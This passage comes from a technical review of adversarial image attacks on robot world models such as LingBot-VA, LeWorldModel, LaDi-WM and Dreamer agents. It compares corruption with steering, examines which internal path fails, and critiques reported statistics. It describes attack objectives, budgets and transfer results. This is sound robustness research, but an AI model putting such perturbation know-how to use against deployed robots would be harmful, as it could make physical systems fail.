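| Budget ε | Corruption by attack | Corruption by random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 (30°) | 0.002 (4°) | about 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 (37°) | 0.006 (6°) | about 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 (43°) | 0.013 (9°) | about 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 (58°) | 0.109 (27°) | about 4 |

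The paper's headline figure, that the attack has "roughly 60×" the effect of random noise, comes from the smallest budget, where the noise value has only one significant digit. The measure, 1 − cos, also exaggerates the difference because it grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. In degrees, the attack turned the prediction about eight times as far as noise did at ε = 0.05, and about twice as far at ε = 0.8. Even so, the damage was visible in the decoded frames, which showed smeared and ghosted objects at ε = 0.2.

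Later measurements on LingBot-VA suggest that attacks have a smaller advantage over noise. At 4/255, Dai and colleagues found that noise moved the predicted future by 0.40 of its length and their attack moved it by 0.64. If the length stays about the same, these figures correspond to corruption of roughly 0.08 and 0.20. Their attack targeted the robot's action rather than the largest change in the future, so a lower ratio is unsurprising. The noise figure is harder to explain because it is well above what Chen and colleagues report even at ε = 0.2. The model checkpoint or the type of noise may explain the difference, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the 60-fold ratio as a general property of the model.

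*BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) attacks models that generate video step by step in response to a user's controls. The attacker sees only the first image and knows neither the true future nor the controls. The default attack makes the model remove too little noise at each step, which leaves incomplete structures that later steps build on. To make the attack work across camera paths, the method repeatedly searches for paths on which the attack is weak and optimizes it for those. The altered images look almost unchanged, but the videos generated from them lose their structure and stop following the controls.

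Steering was much harder when the target was another scene. Chen and colleagues tried to make LingBot-VA predict the future of a different scene on eight tasks, with a budget of 0.2. The attack closed 0.207 of the gap on average, compared with −0.002 for noise. None of the eight attempts passed a verifier's check, and the decoded frames still showed the original scene. In one example, the target was a different kitchen layout, but the frames showed the same table with a basket and cans, with mild artifacts.

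The attack worked better with a target closer to the clean prediction. This target was the prediction for the same image with a different instruction, and its cosine similarity to the clean prediction was 0.89 before the attack began. The attack closed 45% to 52% of the gap and fooled the verifier in all five trials, while noise fooled it in one of five.

Chen and colleagues argue that steering is harder than corruption because it has to reach a particular point on the manifold of natural futures, whereas corruption can succeed almost anywhere off it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that an attacker cannot steer the model to an arbitrary scene, since failing to find a suitable image doesn't prove that none exists. The 0.207 is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve at that budget.

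The attacks also changed the predicted frames far more than the encoding of the current frame. The ratio of the two changes was 24.5 at ε = 0.1, 8.7 at 0.2, 3.6 at 0.4 and 2.1 at 0.8. It fell because the change in the encoding grew about 32-fold over this range, while the change in the predicted frames grew less than threefold. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack specifically exploits the model's imagination. But the attack was optimized to change the future frames, which partly explains why the ratio is above 1. The experiment still shows that a model can encode the present almost correctly and make a badly wrong prediction.

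An attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for every image. Chen and colleagues optimized one perturbation on two tasks and applied it unchanged to two new tasks. Corruption on the new tasks was 0.199, compared with 0.039 for noise and 0.356 for the attack on its original tasks. Much of the effect carried over, although two tasks are a small test.

Dai and colleagues went further and used one perturbation for every frame, camera and task in a suite. At 4/255, it cut LingBot-VA's success rate across the four LIBERO suites from 92–100% to 2–11%. The attack steered the action and did not have to make the predicted future match a chosen scene. As in the two-coordinate example, the direction of a change can matter more than its size. The attack worked mainly through small parts of the change it caused inside the video network. The largest direction held 41% of the change's energy (its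 squared size) but on its own reproduced only 7% of the effect on the action. The next 15 directions together held 14% of the energy, and removing them canceled 73% of the effect.

### Moving one object in LeWorldModel

Bhosikar and colleagues steered LeWorldModel toward a much more modest target. Most of their tests use Push-T, a flat simulated arena in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. The attacker first renders a false scene that is identical to the real one except that the block is 17 pixels away. The encoder turns this scene into a target, z*, and projected gradient descent then looks for an image o′ within the pixel budget that minimizes

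‖E(o′) − z*‖²

The search takes about half a second per image on one GPU and needs only the encoder's weights.

An attacker who falsifies the block's position in LeWorldModel controls most of the planner's objective, because the latent encoding is more sensitive to the block than to the agent. A one-pixel shift of the block moves the encoding by 0.82 units on average, compared with 0.28 for the same shift of the agent. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene to another reproduces 99% of the mean squared distance between the two scenes.

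Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network on clean images to read object positions from latents, then used it to check what the altered encodings represent. After an attack at 4/255, the network placed the block closer to the false position than to the true one in 73% of scenes, and in 98% at 8/255. The agent's decoded position moved by about 6 pixels. When the false position was 35 pixels away from the true one, the rates were 24% at 4/255 and 90% at 8/255, so larger displacements needed a larger budget. Random noise at 8/255 shifted the block's decoded position closer to the false one in fewer than 1% of scenes.

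The planner then pursued the false goal. Across the four LeWorldModel environments, attacks on the goal image gave these results:

| Environment | Success, clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | With a real image of the false goal | Squared distance closed at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 97% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 86% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 82% |
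| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 97% |

In the column for a real image of the false goal, the planner receives that image in place of the true goal. On Push-T, perturbing the true goal image by 4/255 did about 80% as much damage as this replacement. At 8/255, the block ended up closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes. Perturbing the live camera frames instead of the goal image reduced success on Push-T to 35.3% at 4/255.

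Steering the latents did not always stop the robot from succeeding. In Cube, the attack closed nearly the whole distance, but in 73.2% of episodes the cube started within tolerance of its goal. Without an attack, the planner solved only 38.8% of the other episodes, so there were few successes for the attack to prevent.

The Reacher experiments show that a planner can also fail without any false object position. When Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered a goal frame with the arm in the same position, their renderer shifted the checkered floor pattern relative to the training data. This moved the encoding by a squared distance of 223, more than the 193 caused by moving the arm 23 degrees. Using the new image as the goal reduced success from 56% to 27%, even though the target arm position was unchanged. The latents had moved off-manifold, away from those the model produces for its usual images.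 Bhosikar and colleagues therefore took their false Reacher goals from real frames in the dataset, since they could otherwise have mistaken a rendering error for successful steering.

### Why the two steering results differ

The gap between 0.207 for LingBot-VA and 82–97% for LeWorldModel is partly a matter of units. Chen and colleagues use distance, while Bhosikar and colleagues use squared distance, which gives higher percentages for the same movement. Converted approximately, the comparison is as follows:

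| Attack | Distance closed | Squared distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, different scene, ε = 0.2 | 21% | 37% |
| LingBot-VA, different instruction, ε = 0.1 to 0.4 | 46–52% | 71–77% |
| LeWorldModel, one object moved, 8/255 | 58–83% | 82–97% |

The pixel budget does not explain the remaining difference. A budget of 0.2 is at least 25 brightness steps on either of the usual pixel scales, well above the 8 steps used on LeWorldModel.

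The choice of target probably explains much of the rest. Bhosikar and colleagues changed one object and kept everything else, whereas a false future for another scene has to replace the background, the objects and their layout. On Push-T, their target was still about 17 units away in latent space, compared with a typical 19.7 between unrelated scenes, because LeWorldModel's distances level off after the block has moved a few dozen pixels. The target seems to have been reachable because it involved moving the block, and the encoder is highly sensitive to the block's position.

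Bhosikar and colleagues measure distance at the encoder's output, whereas Chen and colleagues measure it after LingBot-VA has generated the whole predicted future. The goal image never goes through the predictor, so the 82–97% that Bhosikar and colleagues report describes reachable encodings, E(o_g + δ), not reachable predicted futures. Their attack on the camera frames does send false encodings through the predictor, and the fall in success suggests that the error persists through prediction, but the distance figures come from the goal-image attack.

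Architecture may also widen the gap. LeWorldModel compresses a frame into 192 numbers, so the attacker has far more pixel values to adjust than latent values to match. LingBot-VA predicts video latents for several frames, so an attacker who wants a different scene must change many parts of the prediction consistently. No one has tested the same target on both models, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the target and how much from the architecture.

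The LeWorldModel results, however, limit the claim that world models are easy to corrupt but hard to steer. A small pixel change can produce latents close to those of a natural but false scene, and moving one object by 17 pixels is enough to make a planner fail. Detectors that look for off-manifold latents may also miss false predictions, because these can lie on the manifold.

An oracle attacker can steer a prediction as easily as corrupt it. If the target is within ρ of the true prediction, the attacker sets η = z_tgt − z and reaches it exactly, with no search. If the target is farther away, a step of length ρ straight toward it closes a fraction ρ / ‖z_tgt − z‖ of the gap. The difficulty that Chen and colleagues found in steering LingBot-VA therefore comes from the map between images and predictions, which an attacker who can write to z bypasses.

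## Why can an attack on the image not show which internal path failed?

An attack on the camera image changes everything the robot's software computes from that image, so if the robot then fails its task, several internal errors could be responsible. A dependency graph makes the problem easier to see.

An arrow leads from the image o to the encoder's features, e = E(o). From e, the direct path leads straight to the action, and the imagination path leads there through the predicted latents z. A perturbation δ changes e, so it disturbs both paths at once. For a small change, leaving out the instruction (which the attacker doesn't touch),

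change in action ≈ (∂A/∂e + ∂A/∂z · ∂W/∂e) × change in e

The first term in the brackets comes from the direct path, and the product comes from the imagination path. An image attack shows only their sum, which is called the total effect in causal analysis.

LaDi-WM has a more complicated graph. The world model that Huang and colleagues built takes both the image features and the policy's draft actions as input, and the draft itself depends on the image. An altered image can therefore change z through the features or through the draft. Suppose the attack spoils only the draft. The world model may then correctly predict what the bad draft would do. In that case, z differs from its value without the attack even though the prediction contains no error, so a change in z does not prove that the world model failed.

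### Two systems that no image attack can tell apart

A toy example with one number for each quantity shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Let

action = αe + βz, with z = γe

Here α is the strength of the direct path, β is the strength of the link from prediction to action, and γ is the world model. Substituting the second equation into the first gives action = (α + βγ)e. The table below compares a system that ignores its predictions with one that uses only its predictions.

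| System | α | β | γ | Action changes by, if an image attack adds 0.1 to e | Action changes by, if someone adds 0.1 to z and leaves the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Predictive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two systems compute the same e, z and action for every image, altered or not, so a researcher can't tell them apart by logging these values, however many image attacks they run. They can calculate γ from e and z, but that leaves two unknowns, α and β, in the single equation α + βγ = 1. A system with α = β = 0.5 fits it equally well. Changing z while keeping the image fixed does distinguish the systems, because the action then changes by β times the change in z.

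By the same algebra, a robot that withstands every image attack may still be vulnerable to an attack on z. With α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 1, the two paths cancel, so no image attack changes the action. But the action still depends on z, so an attacker who could change z directly would change the action.

Real networks are not linear, and two of them are unlikely to be exactly equivalent. But nonlinearity also makes it harder to identify the failed path, because the separate effects of the two paths may not sum to their combined effect. For example, a robot might drop its cup if either the direct features or the prediction is bad. If an image attack spoils both, repairing only one won't prevent the drop, so each path looks harmless when a researcher tests it this way.

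Many world models generate the future from random noise, so a researcher can partly separate the two paths by redrawing that noise while keeping the image and the noise for the action fixed. This changes z but not e, so any change in the action must come through z. Attacking the image contributes nothing to this finding, which comes from varying z.

### The same ambiguity in trained models

Two of the models that Dai and colleagues attacked are similar to the pair in the table. Fast-WAM's action generator cannot read the predicted future, so β is zero by design, while FastWAM-Joint's can. Dai and colleagues ran the 4/255 attack on the action described earlier against both models, in a standard version that lets the predicted future change freely. Without an attack, Fast-WAM succeeded in 94% to 99% of episodes, depending on the LIBERO suite, and FastWAM-Joint in 98% to 100%. With the attack,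 both succeeded in 0% of episodes on all four suites.

The success rates are therefore the same, but the attack worked differently inside the two models. In Fast-WAM, it could only affect the action through the direct path. In FastWAM-Joint, replacing the attacked future with the clean one removed 64% of the attack's effect on the action.

Knowing which model was attacked is also not enough to identify the path an attack uses. In the version of the attack that keeps the predicted future close to the clean one, restoring the clean future removed only 12% of the effect. The model, the pixel budget and the near-total failure were the same, but the main path had changed, which only a measurement inside the model revealed.

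If models that use predictions differently also differ in robustness, it is risky to attribute the difference to imagination, as the results in *BadWAM* show. Li and colleagues attacked one model that predicts no future at run time, one that predicts the future and the action jointly, and one that first generates a future and then works out the actions from it. They tried only to change the action, with a budget of about 8/255.

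| Model | LIBERO, clean | LIBERO, attacked | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No future at run time | 96.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Future and action jointly | 98.1% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Future first, then action | 98.4% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

On LIBERO, the model without run-time predictions lost the most, but on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, the model that relies most explicitly on a generated future did. Neither result shows whether imagination protects a robot, because the models differ in more than one respect. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own comparisons in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. They found large differences between policies that can read a generated future and matched policies that cannot, but they had trained the policies separately. They had to alter the generated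 future inside a single trained policy to find out whether it affected the action.

Li and colleagues also compared failed and successful episodes under attack. The action tended to change more in the failed episodes, but the changes in the predicted future z overlapped between the two groups, so their size was a poor guide to whether the robot would fail.

Measuring closed-loop success makes the failed path even harder to identify, because each action changes the next image. In one episode that Li and colleagues show, the attacked robot first moves toward the right objects. Its actions then drift, it knocks things over, and it fails to grasp the second object. A world model that receives an image of toppled objects may predict badly even if nobody has altered that image. Poor predictions late in an episode may therefore result from early errors on the direct path.

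### Does normal performance reveal the path?

A robot's performance without an attack gives some indication of how much it uses its predictions. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of one design on RoboTwin. The variant that generates no future at run time succeeded in 91.8% of trials, and the two that generate one succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%. A robot can evidently act well through the direct path alone, but the variants that generate a future may still use it.

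Information about the future can also be present in a network without influencing the action. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined the features that Fast-WAM's action generator reads. Linear models could predict upcoming changes in the scene from these features, and did so better in deeper layers. The researchers then erased the part of this information that the robot's own state and actions didn't explain. This changed the action less than redrawing the random noise used to generate it. An image attack that destroyed the same information would appear to seriously damage the model's ability to predict, yet it might hardly affect what the robot does.

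At the other extreme, LaDi-WM's predictions greatly improve its average success on long tasks, though the benefit varies widely between tasks. Two rounds of refinement raised success from 35.0% to 83.3% for putting soup and cream cheese in a basket, but only from 40.0% to 45.0% for putting both moka pots on the stove. These figures measure how much the predictions help when the images are intact. An attack could still do all its damage through the direct path, since the policy reads the current features at every round.

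### The attack on the LaDi-WM planner

Chen and colleagues describe the failure in their LaDi-WM experiment as the first real task failure caused specifically by an attack on imagination. They attacked LaDi-WM's policy after adding a ranking step that chooses among four candidate actions every five steps. The attack alters the image to make the predictions wrong. All results come from one LIBERO task, with 20 episodes per condition.

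Without perturbation, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 episodes. At ε = 0.01, it succeeded in 14 of 20 with random noise and 1 of 20 under attack. At ε = 0.03, it succeeded in 13 of 20 with random noise and 1 of 20 under attack.

The difference between noise and attack at 0.01 is far too large to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁴ from Fisher's exact test, which is consistent with the counts. The robot did slightly better with noise than without, which is almost certainly luck and gives an idea of how much results can vary with 20 episodes. The experiment shows that a small, deliberately chosen change to the image makes this system fail when noise of the same size does not. This is a total effect, which would look the same whether the failure came from the ranking, the refinement or the direct use of the image.

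The clean success rate of 55% is also lower than expected. Huang and colleagues report at least 85% on each of the ten long tasks when training on all the data, and their results range from 45.0% to 88.3% with ten demonstrations per task. The lower rate may be due to a policy trained on less data, a difference in setup, or harm done by the ranking step itself. Chen and colleagues do not report how the same policy performs without that step, so the step's effect is unknown even without an attack.

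They identify the task only as "task 4". If the number follows Huang and colleagues' list, this is the moka-pot task, where predictions added just five points. That task would be a poor test of whether corrupted predictions do harm, because predictions hardly help on it. But "task 4" may well be a different task, because Chen and colleagues' numbering for LingBot-VA starts at zero and doesn't match that list.

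### Splitting the image between scoring and execution

Chen and colleagues then tried to locate the failure. Their system uses the camera image once to score the candidates and again to produce the action it executes. In normal operation, both steps receive the same image. In the probe, the researchers supplied the clean image to one step and the attacked image to the other, at ε = 0.06. Four of the five conditions form a square:

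| | Clean image for execution | Attacked image for execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean image for scoring** | 11/20 (0.55) | 0/20 |
| **Attacked image for scoring** | 12/20 (0.60) | 0/20 |

In the fifth condition, random noise of matched magnitude left 8 successes in 20 (0.40).

The robot failed every time the execution step received the attacked image, whichever image the scoring step received. When the execution step received a clean image, attacking the scoring step's image had no visible effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the outer ranking layer did not cause the failures. At this budget, the attack evidently did not need to affect that layer to make the robot fail.

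However, twenty episodes are too few to show that attacked scoring is harmless. A 95% interval for the difference between 12 and 11 successes runs from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 33, so the results are consistent with attacked scoring having lowered this robot's success rate by 20 percentage points.

Even if the true difference is zero, this would not show that a planner withstands corrupted predictions, because there are at least two other explanations. First, the ranking may never have mattered. The four candidates are samples for the same situation, and if they are nearly alike, a planner that chose among them at random would do just as well. A control with random selection would test this. Second, the attack may have shifted all four predictions in a similar way. If every score falls by the same amount, the order stays the same and the planner makes the same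 choice, however badly the predictions are damaged. Chen and colleagues optimized the perturbation to corrupt predictions in general, and an attack optimized to promote one bad candidate might have done better.

A record of the planner's choices would help distinguish these cases. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues propose a simple test of this kind, which is to check whether an error changes any decision that matters for safety, such as the order of the candidate plans. Chen and colleagues list wrong selections by the planner among their measures of harm, but they don't report how often these occur or specify the scoring rule.

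The budget is a further difficulty, because the headline result is at 0.01 and the probe is at 0.06. Chen and colleagues call 0.06 the saturation regime, where random noise also makes success collapse. Noise had a milder effect in the probe than that description suggests, since the difference between 8 successes and 11 is well within chance. With attacked execution, success is already zero, so corrupted scoring cannot reduce it further. At a smaller budget, execution might succeed more often, which might reveal errors in ranking. The probe also cannot show that the failure at 0.01 took the same path. Dai and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because two attacks on one model reached the action by different paths even at the same budget.

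### What remains inside the execution step

The execution step has the same problem on a smaller scale. Direct vision and refinement depend on the same picture and the same two image encoders, DINO and SigLIP, so an attacked image disturbs both. The zero in the right-hand column is again a total effect, now for a smaller part of the system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and explicitly decline to blame direct vision alone.

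A researcher can still separate the two routes by splitting the input, so their conclusion that only direct changes to z could do this is too strong. It does hold for an outsider with access to one camera image, who can't separate the routes with any choice of δ. The researcher can run both the clean and the attacked image through the encoder, then give the policy the clean features and the world model the attacked ones, or the reverse. The draft action also has to be controlled, because an attacked draft changes the prediction even when the world model receives clean features. If the policy receives clean features and the draft is held at its clean value, any failure would have to come through the prediction. The false prediction would also be one that a permitted image can cause, which isn't guaranteed when someone edits z by hand.

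Chen and colleagues neither ran this test on LaDi-WM nor changed its z directly. They therefore motivate the oracle threat model with an experiment in which they did not apply it.

### Is this the failure of a planner that trusts its predictions?

The LaDi-WM result is central to Chen and colleagues' argument. Their opening figure contrasts a reactive policy, LingBot-VA, whose success rate falls only from 0.978 to 0.966 under attack, with the LaDi-WM planner, whose success rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05. They conclude that a robust policy does not guarantee that a planner or verifier relying on the same kind of predictions will be robust. This is logically true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

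In the LaDi-WM system, the ranking step is the part that relies on the system's predictions. Attacking that step alone caused no detectable harm, while attacking the execution step alone reduced success to zero. The execution step is essentially LaDi-WM's own policy, which uses z as one input among several and receives new images as the robot moves. It fits what Chen and colleagues call a reactive policy, a category they describe as robust, yet it failed at the budget used in the probe.

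One could reasonably reply that refinement also relies on predictions, because the policy revises its action after reading z, and Huang and colleagues found that this revision helps a great deal on most tasks. If corrupted refinement caused the failure, the fault would still lie in imagination, though in a policy rather than in a planner that ranks futures. The probe is equally compatible with that account and with a policy that misread the altered image.

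Comparing LaDi-WM with LingBot-VA cannot show which path failed, because the two systems differ in architecture, success before the attack and amount of testing. LingBot-VA was tested on 143 to 190 episodes per condition over ten tasks, and LaDi-WM on 20 episodes of one task. The attack budgets in the figure also differ, at 0.8 and 0.01. A fairer comparison would run LaDi-WM with and without the ranking step under the same attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the narrow scope and call for a study of several tasks, with 20 to 50 episodes each, before drawing general conclusions.

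Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their October 2026 survey. They describe the probe as high-budget and limited to one task, and note that a clean image in the final step largely restores performance even when scoring is attacked. Because that image is used for both direct vision and refinement, they conclude that the failure cannot be attributed specifically to either one from this probe. They also caution against treating the results for LingBot-VA and LaDi-WM as a matched ranking of robustness, because the researchers used different interventions on different architectures.

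The survey attributes a failure to the earliest point at which something relevant to safety became corrupted. If the evidence cannot identify a single point, it leaves the attribution open or lists the remaining candidates. In any image attack, the image is corrupted first, so the open question is how the error traveled from there to the action. For LaDi-WM at ε = 0.06, it could have traveled through direct vision, refinement, or both. At ε = 0.01, where the headline result lies, no one has ruled out the ranking step either.

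## Does an image attack aimed at one component show that the component is at fault?

An attacker who can change only the camera image can still choose which part of the model to disturb. Projected gradient descent can maximize almost any quantity that depends smoothly on the pixels, such as the error in the latent state. This quantity is called the attack's loss. If an attack whose loss targets one component makes the robot fail, that component looks like the weak point.

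*ARB4WM*, a benchmark for Dreamer-style agents, relies on this reasoning. Its stated aim is to diagnose where perturbations disrupt an agent, and it criticizes earlier studies for not explaining which internal components are responsible. But the attack's loss only guides the search for a perturbation. The altered image then passes through the whole agent and may do its damage in a component that the loss does not include.

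### Five losses for one image

A Dreamer agent's latent state combines the memory it carries from step to step, h, with a randomly sampled part, s. The agent samples s from a distribution q that depends on the new frame. The predictor's distribution for s, p, is computed without that frame. The actor network uses the combined features f = [s, h] to produce a distribution over actions, π, and the critic network uses them to estimate future reward, V(f).

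| Attack | Loss to maximize | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | D_KL(π_clean ‖ π_adv) | The actor prefers different actions |
| Policy entropy | H(π_adv) | The actor's choices become more random |
| Value suppression | −V(f_adv) | The critic expects little reward |
| Latent drift | ‖s_adv − s_clean‖² + ‖h_adv − h_clean‖² | The latent state moves away from its clean value |
| Dynamics consistency | D_KL(q ‖ p) | The state inferred from the image disagrees with the predicted one |

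The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. All five are white-box attacks on the image.

The last two losses overlap because attacks that increase either one act on the agent's estimate of the current state. In a standard Dreamer agent, h and p are already fixed when a new frame arrives, so perturbing that frame cannot change either of them until the next step. The perturbation can increase the drift only by changing s, and the disagreement only by changing q.

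### What the benchmark found

*ARB4WM* tests four agents, Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, which work the same way at run time but learned their latent states with different training losses. It tests them on ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as pressing a button, and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as balancing a pole. Each result averages 20 runs. The single-step attack changes the image once, by up to ε per pixel, while the iterative attack takes ten steps of ε/10. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of MetaWorld episodes and averaged 859 to 943 points out of 1,000 on the Control Suite tasks.

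The main measure is average performance over a range of attack budgets, as a share of the maximum score. It reflects ordinary skill as well as robustness, because an agent that scores 859 without an attack can hardly get more than 0.86 with one. The table below shows results for two of the agents, averaged over single-step and iterative attacks. The last column counts how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each loss damaged most.

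| Attack | MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld, Dreamer-InfoNCE | Control, R2-Dreamer | Control, Dreamer-InfoNCE | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 | – |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 | 28 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 | 32 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 | 4 |
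| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 | 4 |

According to the paper's abstract, attacks on value estimates, latent representations and dynamics can be as damaging as directly disrupting the policy. This is true of value suppression, and latent drift is almost as damaging as policy divergence. The dynamics attack was the weakest of the five in every column of the table, though it was the most damaging in four of the 80 combinations.

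On the control tasks, the choice of target mattered much less than the use of gradients. For each agent, the five losses gave results within 0.08 of one another, while noise left performance at least 0.38 higher than any of the losses did.

### Why an attack on the critic works

*ARB4WM* attributes the strength of value suppression to the critic's role, arguing that the agent may avoid useful actions if the critic underestimates promising states. This can happen during training, when the actor learns from the critic's estimates. But the benchmark attacks trained agents with fixed weights, and a trained Dreamer agent chooses its actions without using the critic. If the episode were replayed with the critic deleted, using the recorded attacked images and the same random seeds, the robot would make exactly the same movements.

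The loss that was most often the most damaging therefore targets a component that cannot have caused any of the failures. The likely explanation is that the attack can lower V(f) only by changing f, which the actor also reads. For small changes, a simplified form of the benchmark's own approximation makes this clear:

change in f ≈ J_f δ

change in value ≈ J_V × (change in f)

change in action ≈ J_A × (change in f)

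Each J is a matrix of sensitivities. The attacker chooses δ for its effect on the value, but the last line determines how the robot moves. A critic learns to give low values to states where something has gone wrong. The perturbation may make f resemble such a state, in which case the actor responds to a problem that does not exist.

The same objection applies to two of the other losses. *ARB4WM* suggests that the dynamics attack can "impair planning through imagination", but these agents do not plan with imagined futures while acting. The entropy attack widens the distribution of actions, which would not affect an agent that always takes the mean action. If the attack made such an agent fail, it must also have shifted the mean.

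Two smaller experiments also suggest that the attacks disturb shared features. In one, which used only a single frame from one task, the researchers covered parts of the image and measured how much the actor's mean action changed. The target the arm had to reach accounted for about 3.4% of the total change without an attack, and between 2.2% and 2.4% under the five attacks. The attack on the critic therefore altered what the actor responded to about as much as the attacks on the actor itself did.

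In the other experiment, perturbations computed on one agent also harmed the other three, and those from the value suppression and policy entropy attacks transferred best. So an agent can fail because of an attack on a different agent's critic.

The conclusion about the critic depends on the type of agent. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in background, lighting and camera position rather than attacks, but its agent, TD-MPC2, is relevant here because it plans at run time and uses a single encoder to supply the dynamics model, the value networks and the planner. A false value estimate could make this planner choose a bad action. However, an image attack on the value estimate would also disturb the predicted states, because both depend on the same encoder, so a failure would not show which of the two was responsible.

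### What a latent-drift loss leaves open

In a Dreamer agent, the actor's only input is f, so every successful image attack must change f, whatever loss it optimizes. Every failure in the benchmark therefore involves some drift in the latent state, and finding drift after a latent-drift attack is weak evidence about what went wrong.

Suppose an attack makes a robot arm miss a button. The encoder may have placed the button in the wrong position, and the actor may have responded sensibly to that position. Or the encoder may have represented the button correctly, and the actor may have overreacted to a small, irrelevant change. The robot misses the button in both cases, so the miss alone doesn't show whether the encoder or the actor needs to be improved.

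The distance in the drift loss cannot distinguish these cases, because it weights all directions in latent space equally, while the actor may be far more sensitive to some than to others. This may be why the attack optimized for the largest latent change was the most damaging in only 4 of 80 combinations. It would be useful to decode object positions from the attacked latents, as Bhosikar and colleagues did for LeWorldModel. If the button's decoded position had changed, the encoder would be the component more likely at fault.

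*ARB4WM* records policy outputs, value estimates and latent states during each run, which is enough data to measure how far each attack moves each quantity. If value suppression moved the latent state as far as the drift attack did, there would be little reason to treat the two attacks as tests of different components. The main tables give performance and visual sensitivity but not this comparison.

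The survey by Wang and colleagues lists *ARB4WM* as a representative attack on "State and Memory". That label reasonably describes what two of its losses target, but it does not show which component is at fault.

The name of an attack can mislead in the same way. In *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a "Latent Space Attack", which sounds as if the attacker writes to latents. They describe it as a grey-box attack that misleads the policy by "perturbing only the perception module", without needing access to the full model. The most natural reading is that the attacker knows the encoder and alters the image to change the encoder's output, though the phrase could also mean changing that output directly. In either case the attack alters the encoding of the present scene, not the predicted latents, so it is not an example of the oracle attacker.

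### Effects that outlast the attack

An image attack can show whether harm continues after the images return to normal, even if it cannot show which component is at fault. *ARB4WM* tests this on four control tasks by attacking only some frames, with budgets up to 0.12. If pixel values span one unit, a budget of 0.12 is about 31 of 255 brightness steps, far more than the 4 or 8 steps common in attacks on robot models. The following averages cover the five losses and exclude random noise.

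| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second half, even with the same number of attacked frames. *ARB4WM* attributes this to errors that stay in the agent's memory and affect later decisions.

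The robot's physical situation could also explain the difference. A simulated walker that falls during the first half has to get up before it can earn more reward, even if its memory is accurate, whereas a walker attacked in the second half has already earned reward and is walking steadily when the attack begins. An agent with no memory would probably show some of the same difference.

The results for sparse attacks favor the physical explanation. R2-Dreamer scored 0.96 with occasional random noise, which is close to its clean score. Attacking every second frame lowered this by about 0.22, while attacking every fourth frame lowered it by only about 0.03. Three clean frames in a row evidently repaired most of the damage, so it seems unlikely that false memories survived for much of the second half. However, a long, uninterrupted attack may corrupt the memory more deeply than attacks on isolated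 frames do. Restoring a clean memory at the halfway point while leaving the robot where it is would separate the two explanations.

The agents also recovered a good deal once the attack stopped. Measured against the same rough baseline, attacking only the first half of the episode caused about 56% of the performance loss of a full-episode attack for R2-Dreamer, and about 62% for Dreamer-InfoNCE. Without any recovery, these figures would have been close to 100%.

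Parmar measures persistence in the latent state itself. The measure compares a recurrent model, perturbed only at step 0, with a memoryless model that receives a fresh perturbation at step k:

A_k = (change in the recurrent model's state at step k) / (change in the memoryless model's state at step k)

Parmar calls a perturbation trajectory-persistent if the amplification ratio A_k is much greater than 1 for steps after the first. The headline 2.26-fold amplification is A₁, the ratio at the first step. The ratio fell to 1.01 at step 2, 0.021 at step 5 and about 0.0001 at step 10, so the experiment did not find a persistent perturbation by Parmar's definition.

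The model was also only a small recurrent network with random weights, and it received 32 numbers per step instead of an image. A version with a randomly sampled latent state had a ratio of 0.65 at the first step, and a DreamerV3 test checkpoint with synthetic images had a ratio of 0.026. In the small network, the perturbation changed total reward by less than 0.2%. These results do not show that memory makes attacks on trained robots much worse.

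Fine-tuning the small network on adversarial examples reduced A₁ from 2.26 to 0.92 (59.5%). The reduction at step 5 was larger, 89.3%, but little of the perturbation was left by then. A lower ratio is useful only if the model still predicts well, since a network that ignored its input would score zero. A network with random weights is a poor test of whether the model still predicts well.

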